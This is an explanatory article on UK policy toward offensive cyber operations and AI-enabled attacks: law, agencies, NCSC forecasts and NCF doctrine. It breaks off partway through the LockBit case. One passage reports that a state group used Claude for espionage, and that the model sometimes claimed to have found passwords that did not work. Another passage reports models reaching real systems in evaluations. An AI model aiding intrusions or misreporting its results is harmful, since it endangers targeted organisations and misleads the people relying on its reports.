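# United Kingdom policy on AI-enabled cyber threats and offensive cyber operations

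## Britain's cyber agencies and the law on state cyber attacks

The United Kingdom defends itself against cyber attacks and carries out its own, which raises the question of how it can also ask other states to accept limits on such attacks. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned since January 2024 that artificial intelligence is making attackers more effective. Its National Cyber Force (NCF), a joint unit of the military and the intelligence agencies, disrupts the systems of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. In 2023 the government hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models.

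The government believes limits should apply to how states use offensive cyber capabilities. Wright (2018) set out this position as Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, the first speech by a minister to put the British view on record. Wright argued that every state has the right to build such a capability, and that doing so does not destabilise cyberspace because every state must follow international law when using it. On this view, Britain can run a hacking force and condemn other countries' attacks without contradicting itself, provided the law draws a line between the two. Britain draws that line in a way that gives its own operators more freedom than some of its allies would.

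### The agencies and what they do

GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the government set up under the cyber security strategy of November 2016, assesses threats and helps the country defend against them. According to *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), published by the National Cyber Force (NCF), the government created the force in 2020 by building on an earlier National Offensive Cyber Programme and putting staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's science laboratory and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) under one command. The Foreign and Defence Secretaries are jointly responsible for it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models.

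Martin (2026), in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*, reported that the government had committed £5 billion through 2030 to the National Cyber Force (NCF), which carries out offensive cyber operations. The King opened the force's permanent headquarters in Samlesbury, Lancashire, on 16 November 2026. That same day, a House of Lords committee called the country "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks from Russia, China and Iran. The force remains secretive. A new commander took over in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*), but officials had still not named the person when the headquarters opened in November.

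Britain's offensive and defensive cyber agencies are closely linked. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is also a partner in the NCF, and the NCF runs operations to support the NCSC against stealthy, long-running hacking campaigns.

An offensive cyber operation adds, deletes or manipulates data on someone else's systems to produce an effect, which may be physical (a pump stops), virtual (a website disappears) or psychological (a commander no longer trusts the data on screen). Espionage copies data and leaves the system running. The break-in can look identical in both cases, and an intruder who broke in to copy data can often delete it too, so a defender who finds an intruder may not know which kind of operation it is.

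Cyber crime differs from state cyber operations in who acts and on what authority. A gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom breaks the Computer Misuse Act. National Cyber Force (NCF) staff work under warrants and authorisations based on statutes such as the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Ministers approve their operations, and judges and a parliamentary committee oversee them. But British statutes don't resolve legal objections from the country where the target computer is located.

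### The Equities Process

Attackers and defenders both want to know about software flaws that the maker has not yet found. If GCHQ reports a flaw, the maker can repair it, which protects everyone who uses the software, including Britain's adversaries. If GCHQ keeps the flaw secret, British operators can use it to get into foreign systems, but anyone else who discovers it can use it too.

GCHQ uses what it calls the Equities Process to decide whether to disclose or keep the flaws it knows about, which it calls "equities". Officials made the process public in November 2018 in *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and admitted that they do not disclose every flaw they find. The fullest account of the steps comes from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for the state's covert powers. According to its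 *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the starting position is always that disclosure serves the national interest. A technical panel of specialists from across the intelligence agencies considers the case first. An Equity Board, led by a senior civil servant who usually comes from the NCSC, then brings in other departments as needed. The board can pass cases up to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the NCSC. IPCO's *The Equities Process* says that keeping a flaw requires a "clear and overriding national security benefit". GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

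Britain's cyber defenders therefore chair the process, which is unusual. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* noted that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, runs the secretariat of the equivalent process in the United States. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that nearly everyone who decides comes from the intelligence world. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quoted Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, arguing against splitting the NCSC from GCHQ. He said the rest of the intelligence community would keep hunting for flaws, and the NCSC would have less say in what happened to them. That is a fair point about where the NCSC should sit, but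 it does not address the companies' complaint, which was about who else should take part in the decisions.

The British process does not cover flaws that the NSA has already shared with GCHQ, SecurityWeek reported. EternalBlue, an NSA tool that was stolen and leaked, shows why this might matter. The WannaCry attack used it in 2017 and hit 150 countries and, by Wright's count, 48 National Health Service trusts. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because a patch had been available for two months and many organisations had not installed it.

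IPCO inspectors who visited GCHQ in 2019 found that it made careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned whether anyone was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws GCHQ retained. IPCO's oversight of the process has had a basis in law since 8 December 2022. It has had no extra money for the work, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 per cent. The public still does not know how many flaws GCHQ keeps. The published accounts also do not state whether the NCF may use them, although IPCO says flaws are retained for "operational purposes", which seems broad enough to include NCF use.

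### Force, intervention and war

No treaty deals specifically with cyber attacks by states, but governments have slowly come to agree that existing law covers them. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, dates the breakthrough to 2013, when a UN group of government experts accepted that the UN Charter applies to what states do with computers. States have argued ever since about how it applies. In the UN working group that ran from 2021 to 2025, members such as Japan, Switzerland and Australia held that existing law is enough, while Russia, China, Iran and others wanted new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines saw no conflict between these positions, since talks about the existing rules could lead to new ones.

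The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021), a statement for the UN experts, states that a cyber operation can count as force if it has the same effects as physical weapons would. It can count as an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence, if its scale and effects match those of a conventional armed attack. Wright's examples were a hostile state interfering with a nuclear reactor and causing widespread loss of life, or disabling air traffic control and bringing down airliners.

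Most hostile state activity stays below that level, so the legal argument has moved to a rule with a lower threshold, the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the rule in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. An intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter that the target state is entitled to decide for itself. Spying and ordinary attempts at influence are not coercive, so the rule does not cover them.

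Coercion is the hard part. Some lawyers take it to mean forcing a state into a particular act or omission. Braverman (2022), in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, the next Attorney General to give a speech on the subject at Chatham House, argued for a wider test, under which it is enough to deprive a state of control over matters that are its own to decide. This helps a good deal with infrastructure. An attacker who blacks out a city may want nothing in particular from its government, and on the narrow test there might be no coercion at all. Braverman then named four sectors and gave examples of operations that could be unlawful in peacetime:

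- energy: cutting power to homes, hospitals or banks, stopping power stations from running, or blocking pipelines and depots so that national supply fails
- essential medical care: shutting down hospital computers, ambulance dispatch, or the supply of medicines and vaccines
- economic stability: disrupting a state's ability to set monetary policy or collect taxes, or the systems behind lending, saving and insurance
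- democratic processes: altering an election count, or stopping voters from registering

Braverman's list is useful because it is concrete, unlike most of the other texts. It applies only to coercive operations, and the assessment depends on their scale and the facts of each case. Braverman called the list non-exhaustive, so it could also cover water, transport and telecommunications, which are not among its four headings. A state that directs or controls a ransomware gang is also responsible for what the gang does.

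All of this is peacetime law. In an armed conflict, cyber operations also come under the law of armed conflict. The 2021 statement applies the usual principles of that law to any operation whose effects amount to an attack. Commanders must distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and act only from military necessity. These principles protect much civilian infrastructure, but they do not exempt all power grids. A power station that supplies an army, for example, can be a lawful target. In the UN talks, Russia and Cuba were wary of applying this law to cyberspace. Britain rejects the argument that doing so would encourage states to militarise cyberspace.

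### The UN norms

Eleven voluntary norms supplement the law. A UN expert group drew them up in 2015, and the General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by them. Norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, is the closest thing states have to an agreed red line. A later group explained it in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Under the norm, a state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" (information and communications technology) that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure "to provide services to the public".

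The word "should" makes the norm a recommendation. "Intentionally" lets a state claim that the damage was accidental, as when malware spreads beyond its target. The reference to international law removes most of the remaining restriction, because the norm does not cover operations that are otherwise lawful. The experts, who came from 25 countries including Britain, the United States, Russia and China, confirmed this when they wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law. They also let each state decide which of its systems are critical, and gave examples including health care, energy, water, finance, education and elections.

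The norm's added force is therefore mainly political. A government that breaks it goes against a text that its own diplomats accepted. The version on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal comes from a 2021 report that all UN members adopted by consensus. Diplomats still do not always separate voluntary norms from binding law in the talks, according to UNIDIR's *Rules, norms and principles* (2026). Britain takes care to separate them when its own duties are at stake. Another norm holds that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts. In 2021 the UK argued that, because states had chosen to call this a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a legal duty.

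Under norm 13(j), states should encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws. GCHQ's practice of keeping some flaws secret fits poorly with this norm, but the UN experts also suggested that governments adopt "impartial legal frameworks" for deciding what to do with flaws. The Equities Process is a framework of this sort, although the technology companies doubted that it was impartial.

### The dispute over sovereignty

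Would Britain break international law if the NCF deleted a terrorist group's propaganda from a server in a third country without asking that country's government? The operation would involve no force or coercion: nobody would die, and the government would lose no power to make its own decisions.

Britain does not accept that sovereignty alone prohibits a state from entering another state's networks. Wright accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system but was not persuaded that a specific ban could be derived from it. The government repeated this in 2021, reasoning that any prohibition on states must have a clear basis in custom or treaty, and that there is no such basis for cyber operations beyond the rule against intervention. Braverman took the same position and added that the law must leave room for the legitimate traffic that crosses borders millions of times a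 second.

France and Norway are among the states that disagree. Norway's 2021 position, which appears in a collection by CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre linked to NATO, is that sovereignty is a rule in its own right and that a cyber operation can break it without coercing anyone. Whether an operation does so depends on its type, how far it intrudes and its consequences. On this view, deleting the propaganda might or might not be unlawful, but Britain would have to justify it. The UN experts did not settle the matter. They agreed in 2021 that sovereignty and the principles that flow from it apply to what states do with computers, which both sides can accept.

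Britain's reading of the law suits a country with an active cyber force, but it limits how Britain can respond when it is the victim. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be illegal, to make the wrongdoer stop. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and may target only the state responsible. Britain does not accept that a state must always give warning first, since a warning could expose secret capabilities. But if the original act was hostile and broke no rule, the victim cannot take countermeasures and may respond only with unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions.

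A foreign service might hide dormant code in a British electricity company for use in a later crisis. Under Norway's reading, Britain would have a basis for calling the intrusion itself unlawful. Under Britain's own reading, that is much harder to say until someone uses the code or threatens to. Norm 13(f) is little help before then, because dormant code has not yet damaged or impaired anything.

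## The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of AI-enabled attacks, 2024 to 2026

The NCSC expects AI to make it easier for intruders to break into an electricity company, which they must do before they can hide dormant code there. It has published three assessments of how AI is changing cyber attacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, each looking about two years ahead. At first it was concerned about convincing phishing emails. By 2025 it was more worried that attackers would use AI to find and exploit software flaws, which has turned out to be the more accurate forecast.

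### How the NCSC makes its forecasts

NCSC analysts draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. When the May 2025 assessment came out, the cabinet minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. The public therefore sees the conclusions without most of the evidence, and can check them mainly by comparing them with later events.

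The analysts express probability in fixed phrases. Each phrase stands for a range on the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across the British government:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40–50% |
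| Likely | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, and something "unlikely" has roughly a three in ten chance of happening. These probabilities are less useful when the predicted event is vague. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly". But they mostly predict that something will increase or become more important, without giving an amount, so it would be hard for them to turn out wrong.

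### January 2024: phishing first, malware later

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, but that some attackers would benefit much more than others. It sorted attackers into three classes by skill and resources, and estimated how much AI would add to each class's existing capabilities at every stage of an attack, which it called "uplift".

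| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
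| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Confusingly, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" on the NCSC's scale.

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access, often with a phishing email. The NCSC expected AI to help all three classes of attacker with this, and novices most. A language model can write a message without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to reveal scams. A large spy agency can already hire people to do that, so it has less to gain. The NCSC warned that by 2025 even people who understood security well would struggle to tell a real password-reset email from a fake one.

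The NCSC expected much less from AI-written malware. Attackers would still need human experts to write good malicious code and find new flaws. A model could produce malware that evades security filters, but only if it was trained on good examples of exploits. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had large enough collections to do this. Organised gangs would gain very little. The assessment's table gives novices a moderate uplift, which is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's judgement in the text that any gains in this area would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. Perhaps the NCSC meant that even basic code helps someone who cannot program.

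GCHQ and the NCF would presumably belong in the top class themselves, but the NCSC's assessments cover attacks on Britain, not how AI might help Britain's own operations.

The NCSC's ransomware forecast followed from its phishing forecast. Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, and a phished password is a common way in. If AI helps more criminals get in this way, more of them can go on to extortion. The NCSC therefore judged that AI would likely add to the global ransomware threat within two years. It also judged that skilled groups would almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay, and that attackers would be able to sort through stolen data faster and pick out the most valuable parts.

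The 2024 forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society, such as artificial general intelligence that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The NCSC said it should keep this assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and attacks that use unknown flaws. The assumption made forecasting easier but excluded the developments that could change the forecast most. The NCSC did not repeat it in 2025 and wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely".

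### May 2025: the race to repair software

Software flaws had replaced phishing as the NCSC's main concern by the time it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them.

The NCSC was especially concerned about flaws that software makers have already announced. When a maker releases a fix, attackers learn where the weakness was and can attack anyone who has not installed it. The time between announcement and attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It expected this to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where the computers that control machinery are poorly protected. AI was also highly likely to help with "zero-days",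 flaws that have no fix, but mainly for skilled groups that could adapt models or build their own.

Defenders can use the same technology to find and repair their own weaknesses. But the NCSC saw only a remote chance that all defenders would have it by 2027, so it predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged. Infrastructure companies were also connecting AI to their own systems, which gave attackers another way in.

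The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. It expected skilled people to stay involved and to automate parts of the work, such as identifying flaws or changing malware quickly to avoid detection.

### November 2026: infrastructure by 2028

The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. It appeared in the same month as the agency's annual review, which contained a more specific forecast than any in the earlier assessments. The NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) listed power stations, airports and hospitals as possible targets and described the attackers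 as financially motivated.

How alarming the forecast is depends on what counts as AI-powered malware. The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that ransomware criminals were already using AI to help with coding. If malware written with that help counts, the forecast is modest and may come true unnoticed. It is a much bigger claim if the malware has to choose its own next steps inside a hospital's network. The NCSC was less careful in the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, which said the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and left out both the probability and the word "ransomware".

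The NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intends to do so. Neither statement estimates how likely China is to attack. The NCSC also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by 2028. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Russia, China and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

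In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at the launch that AI had not created new ways to attack, but he expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could now exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale.

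### What has happened so far

The 2024 forecast's ranking of the stages of an attack soon looked dated. Phishing still matters, but the striking change in 2026 was in finding software flaws, where the NCSC had expected little from AI before 2025. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to Horne, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. This came after the two years that the 2024 assessment covered, so it does not prove the forecast wrong, but it does show why the NCSC was right to change its focus in 2025.

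In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The model did most of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The case was close to what the NCSC had described six months earlier in its judgement on full automation, with skilled people still in charge.

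*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In October attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with an AI hacking tool. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same tool.

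In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. When the NCSC's annual review appeared on 3 November, officials could point to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's view had changed by 24 November, when it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

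These two statements are compatible because victims take time to discover and report break-ins, and attacks can rise markedly but more slowly than the number of known flaws. Outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was, though, because "marked" does not give a figure.

The attacks fit the 2025 assessment well. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The AI tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people, at low cost, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had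 seen, but warned that future tools might be stealthier.

On 1 December, the NCSC's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* reported that AI had solved the hardest of the test networks AISI uses to measure models' hacking ability. Success on a test network, under conditions its examiners choose, does not establish whether criminals have access to the model or would get past the staff and defences of a real company. Still, the result weakens one reason for expecting people to stay involved, which was doubt that AI could complete a long intrusion.

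The 2025 judgement has therefore held so far, but mostly because of its qualifying words. The espionage campaign was advanced but not fully automated, and the autumn attacks, which relied on automation, exploited ordinary weaknesses. "Unlikely" meant there was about a one in three chance that the judgement would be wrong, and after the events of 2026 that chance looks higher.

### The incident figures

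Constantin reported that the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed the team's support and 80 were "nationally significant". According to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, the NCSC handled 429 incidents the year before and rated 204 of them nationally significant, up from 89 in the year to August 2024.

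| Year to August | Incidents handled or supported | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The figures appear to show serious incidents more than doubling and then falling by about 60 per cent. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) called the 2025 proportion, nearly half of all incidents handled, a record high. In 2026 it was under a quarter. There may have been fewer serious attacks, but a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could also explain a drop of that size. Unless the categories stayed the same, the two years are not comparable, and the fall is weak evidence against the NCSC's warnings. The earlier rise is also weak evidence for them, because the totals do not show how many attackers used AI. The 2026 figures also stop on 31 August, just before the "marked rise"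 began.

According to the NCSC, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in 2025–26 began with attackers exploiting internet-facing applications, phishing staff, misusing valid accounts or breaking in through remote services. CPO Magazine reported that three known software flaws were responsible for 29 incidents the previous year. Attackers were already succeeding with old methods before AI made those methods faster.

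In a June 2026 lecture, Horne attributed about three-quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. Accounts of the lecture differ on the total. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports 200 state-linked attacks in the first five months of 2026, while *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, which hosted the lecture, reports just over 200 attacks of all kinds in the year to May. On either count, states are the main attackers of British infrastructure, although the NCSC's most prominent forecast for 2028 is about criminals.

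### Whether defenders keep the advantage

In the 2026 review, the NCSC said it believed the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or run the systems under attack. Defenders can install monitoring, change how the systems work and decide what normal behaviour looks like, while an intruder has to operate inside an environment that someone else controls. The NCSC added that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and careful adoption of AI.

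Six weeks earlier, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had argued nearly the opposite, writing that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action has worked, and they have to act on live systems. A hasty repair might cut off remote access for the whole company. Chismon observed that some board members would see little difference between that and a real attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action, which slows defenders down.

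The two views can both be right, because Chismon was writing about the near term and the review describes an advantage that defenders could have if they invested. The government's plans depend on how soon defenders can close the gap. The most ambitious plan is Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will work inside organisations. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon worries about actions such as blocking, since an agent that blocks the wrong traffic can stop a business from working. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on how to make such actions safe, which Chismon acknowledged nobody has worked out.

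Finding weaknesses is easier to automate. Project DROMOS is a trial of frontier AI on the government's own networks. The NCSC planned it as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. A new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Poireault reported that the October announcements also included £120 million for AISI and £40 million for a unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents.

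These programmes will give organisations better warnings, but the organisations must still act on them. The NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about one recent group of flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites. It also said that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which the victim has not installed an available patch. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations postponed upgrades and kept obsolete systems running to save money. AI can find those systems for their owners, but the owners must still pay for replacements. According to government research cited by the NCSC, malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, more than a hundred times the combined funding announced for Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre.

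The "digital divide" that the NCSC predicted in 2025 describes the position better than an overall advantage for attackers or defenders. A bank that can monitor and quickly repair its systems may well benefit more from AI than its attackers do, but a hospital that depends on equipment its maker no longer updates has little of the control that gives defenders their advantage. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products, which would shift some of the cost to them. Until such measures take effect, Chismon advises continuing to improve security "the traditional way", because AI defence is not ready to rely on.

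## The National Cyber Force's 2023 paper on responsible cyber power

On 4 April 2023 the National Cyber Force (NCF) published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, the first public account of how it plans and justifies offensive cyber operations. The government also named the force's commander, James Babbage, for the first time. Because its operations depend on secrecy, the NCF had less obvious reasons to explain itself than the NCSC, which publishes its assessments so that organisations can prepare for attacks.

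The National Cyber Force published the paper mainly to secure public consent for its work. It accepted that people would ask how offensive cyber operations fit with Britain's commitment to a free and peaceful internet, and argued that more openness would help it keep its "licence to operate". It also hoped to encourage debate about what responsible conduct looks like. It thought publishing might help deter adversaries, but saw limited evidence that cyber operations are a main reason why they hold back.

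### The doctrine of cognitive effect

The NCF tries to change what adversaries do by exploiting their dependence on digital technology. Sometimes it stops them from acting, for instance by preventing a terrorist group from publishing a video. Its more distinctive method, which it calls the "doctrine of cognitive effect", is to undermine people's trust in their own systems.

The NCF has found that it often achieves more by making a system work badly over a period than by disabling it. For example, if the NCF shuts down a hostile organisation's private messaging network, the organisation knows at once that something is wrong and can move to another. If messages instead arrive late, go missing or contain small errors, staff have to check everything. They may blame the software or each other, and their commanders may hesitate to act on what they read. This loss of confidence can last much longer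 than the fault itself.

Ambiguity adds to the effect of an operation. The NCF sometimes intends its targets never to realise they have been attacked, and people who do not know why a system is failing will struggle to repair it. To preserve this ambiguity and avoid helping adversaries improve their defences, the force does not generally acknowledge its operations.

A single operation is rarely decisive, so the NCF combines several into a campaign, often alongside diplomacy, police work or military action. It does not always attack the same target repeatedly, since this may only teach the adversary to protect itself. When it supported the NCSC against long-running hacking groups, it used behavioural science to undermine the groups' methods, and reported that the effects lasted longer than those of earlier operations.

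Under the doctrine, destructive operations "remain an option" where they are the most appropriate solution, but the NCF did not explain what would make them appropriate.

Six experts assessed the paper soon afterwards in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’*. The historian Rory Cormac found the doctrine familiar. Clement Attlee, prime minister at the start of the Cold War, had talked of "pinprick" operations against carefully chosen targets, and in the 1960s Britain ran a programme of covertly exposing information to spread confusion and paranoia. Erica Lonergan was more sceptical, writing that the doctrine rests on "untested and underspecified assumptions" about whether fragile, ambiguous cyber capabilities can steer an adversary's behaviour. A commander who distrusts the data may hesitate, as the NCF hopes, or may assume the worst and act sooner.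 Lonergan also saw a conflict between secrecy and influence, because an adversary who does not know who is responsible for an attack cannot understand its intended message.

### The three principles

The NCF designs its operations to be:

- accountable: legal and ethical, in line with domestic law, international law and national values
- precise: timed and targeted on the basis of a deep understanding of the cyber environment
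- calibrated: planned with a careful assessment of their impact, including the risk of escalation, which operators update as conditions change

Precision is difficult because computer networks are closely connected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* pointed out that an operation against one target can easily have effects elsewhere, so operators need extensive reconnaissance and carefully built tools. The NCF cannot build every tool from scratch in a crisis, so it develops reusable "blocks of capability" and adapts them to each target.

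These principles govern how the NCF works but do not specify what it may attack. The force criticised countries such as Russia and Iran for disabling critical infrastructure "without any regard for the consequences", but it did not promise to avoid attacking such infrastructure itself. A British operation against a power station could satisfy all three principles if it was lawful, well aimed and carefully assessed.

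### From requirement to review

The NCF has said it disrupts activities connected to sanctions evasion. Such an operation would begin with a requirement from another part of government, under priorities set by the National Security Council. Planners would define the objective and what would count as success, and check that a cyber operation could add something that sanctions or law enforcement could not. They would then study the target's systems, write a plan and assess the risks. Lawyers would advise on domestic and international law, and the plan would have to pass several approval stages.

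The operation would also have to fall within GCHQ's statutory functions, which cover national security, economic wellbeing where national security is at stake, and serious crime. Depending on its methods, it would need warrants or authorisations under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 or the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

*New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by academics, officials and security professionals. RUSI published the volume in July with funding from the NCF. In one chapter, Hüsch and Coventry explain that section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a Secretary of State authorise acts abroad that would otherwise make someone liable in Britain. If the target's country identified an operator, they could still be arrested while on holiday abroad.

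After the operation, the NCF would measure the results, review what it had learned and report back. Three outside bodies can also examine its work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews its use of statutory powers, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees it, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear complaints. The tribunal is of limited use to the target of a covert operation, who may never know they have grounds to complain. Dan Lomas, another of the RUSI contributors, observed in 2023 that the parliamentary committee had said little about the force. He also asked what would happen if the Foreign and Defence Secretaries, who share responsibility for the force, disagreed.

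The NCF described this system as one of the strongest in the world. Outsiders can judge its design from the statutes, the commissioner's annual reports and the government's legal statements, but they cannot see the warrants or the targets, or find out how many operations ministers refused. The law restricts what anyone may disclose about warrants, and MacColl and colleagues describe an "almost complete lack of primary evidence" about the operations.

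Newsroom America's *UK General Confirms Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that General Sir Rob Magowan, who leads Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed in November that Britain had conducted offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. If the report is accurate, his confirmation is a notable departure from the government's usual silence, but a list of countries does not let anyone check whether the operations were precise or calibrated.

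### The LockBit case

Because NCF operations are secret, Kello and Harknett used a police operation, Operation Cronos, to illustrate how the doctrine might work. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which fights serious and organised crime, led the operation against the ransomware group LockBit in early 2024, with law enforcement agencies from other countries. The NCA designed it without formal guidance from the NCF's doctrine.

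LockBit was then the most prolific ransomware group. It let affiliates use its software in return for a share of the proceeds. It had targeted more than 2,500 victims and extorted over $500 million.

The NCA broke into LockBit's systems and stayed there unnoticed for a long time. It then took over the platform on which affiliates ran their attacks and the website where the group published stolen data. The agencies took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and gained access to over 1,500 decryption tools. LockBit could no longer send its affiliates secure instructions or organise a move to new systems.

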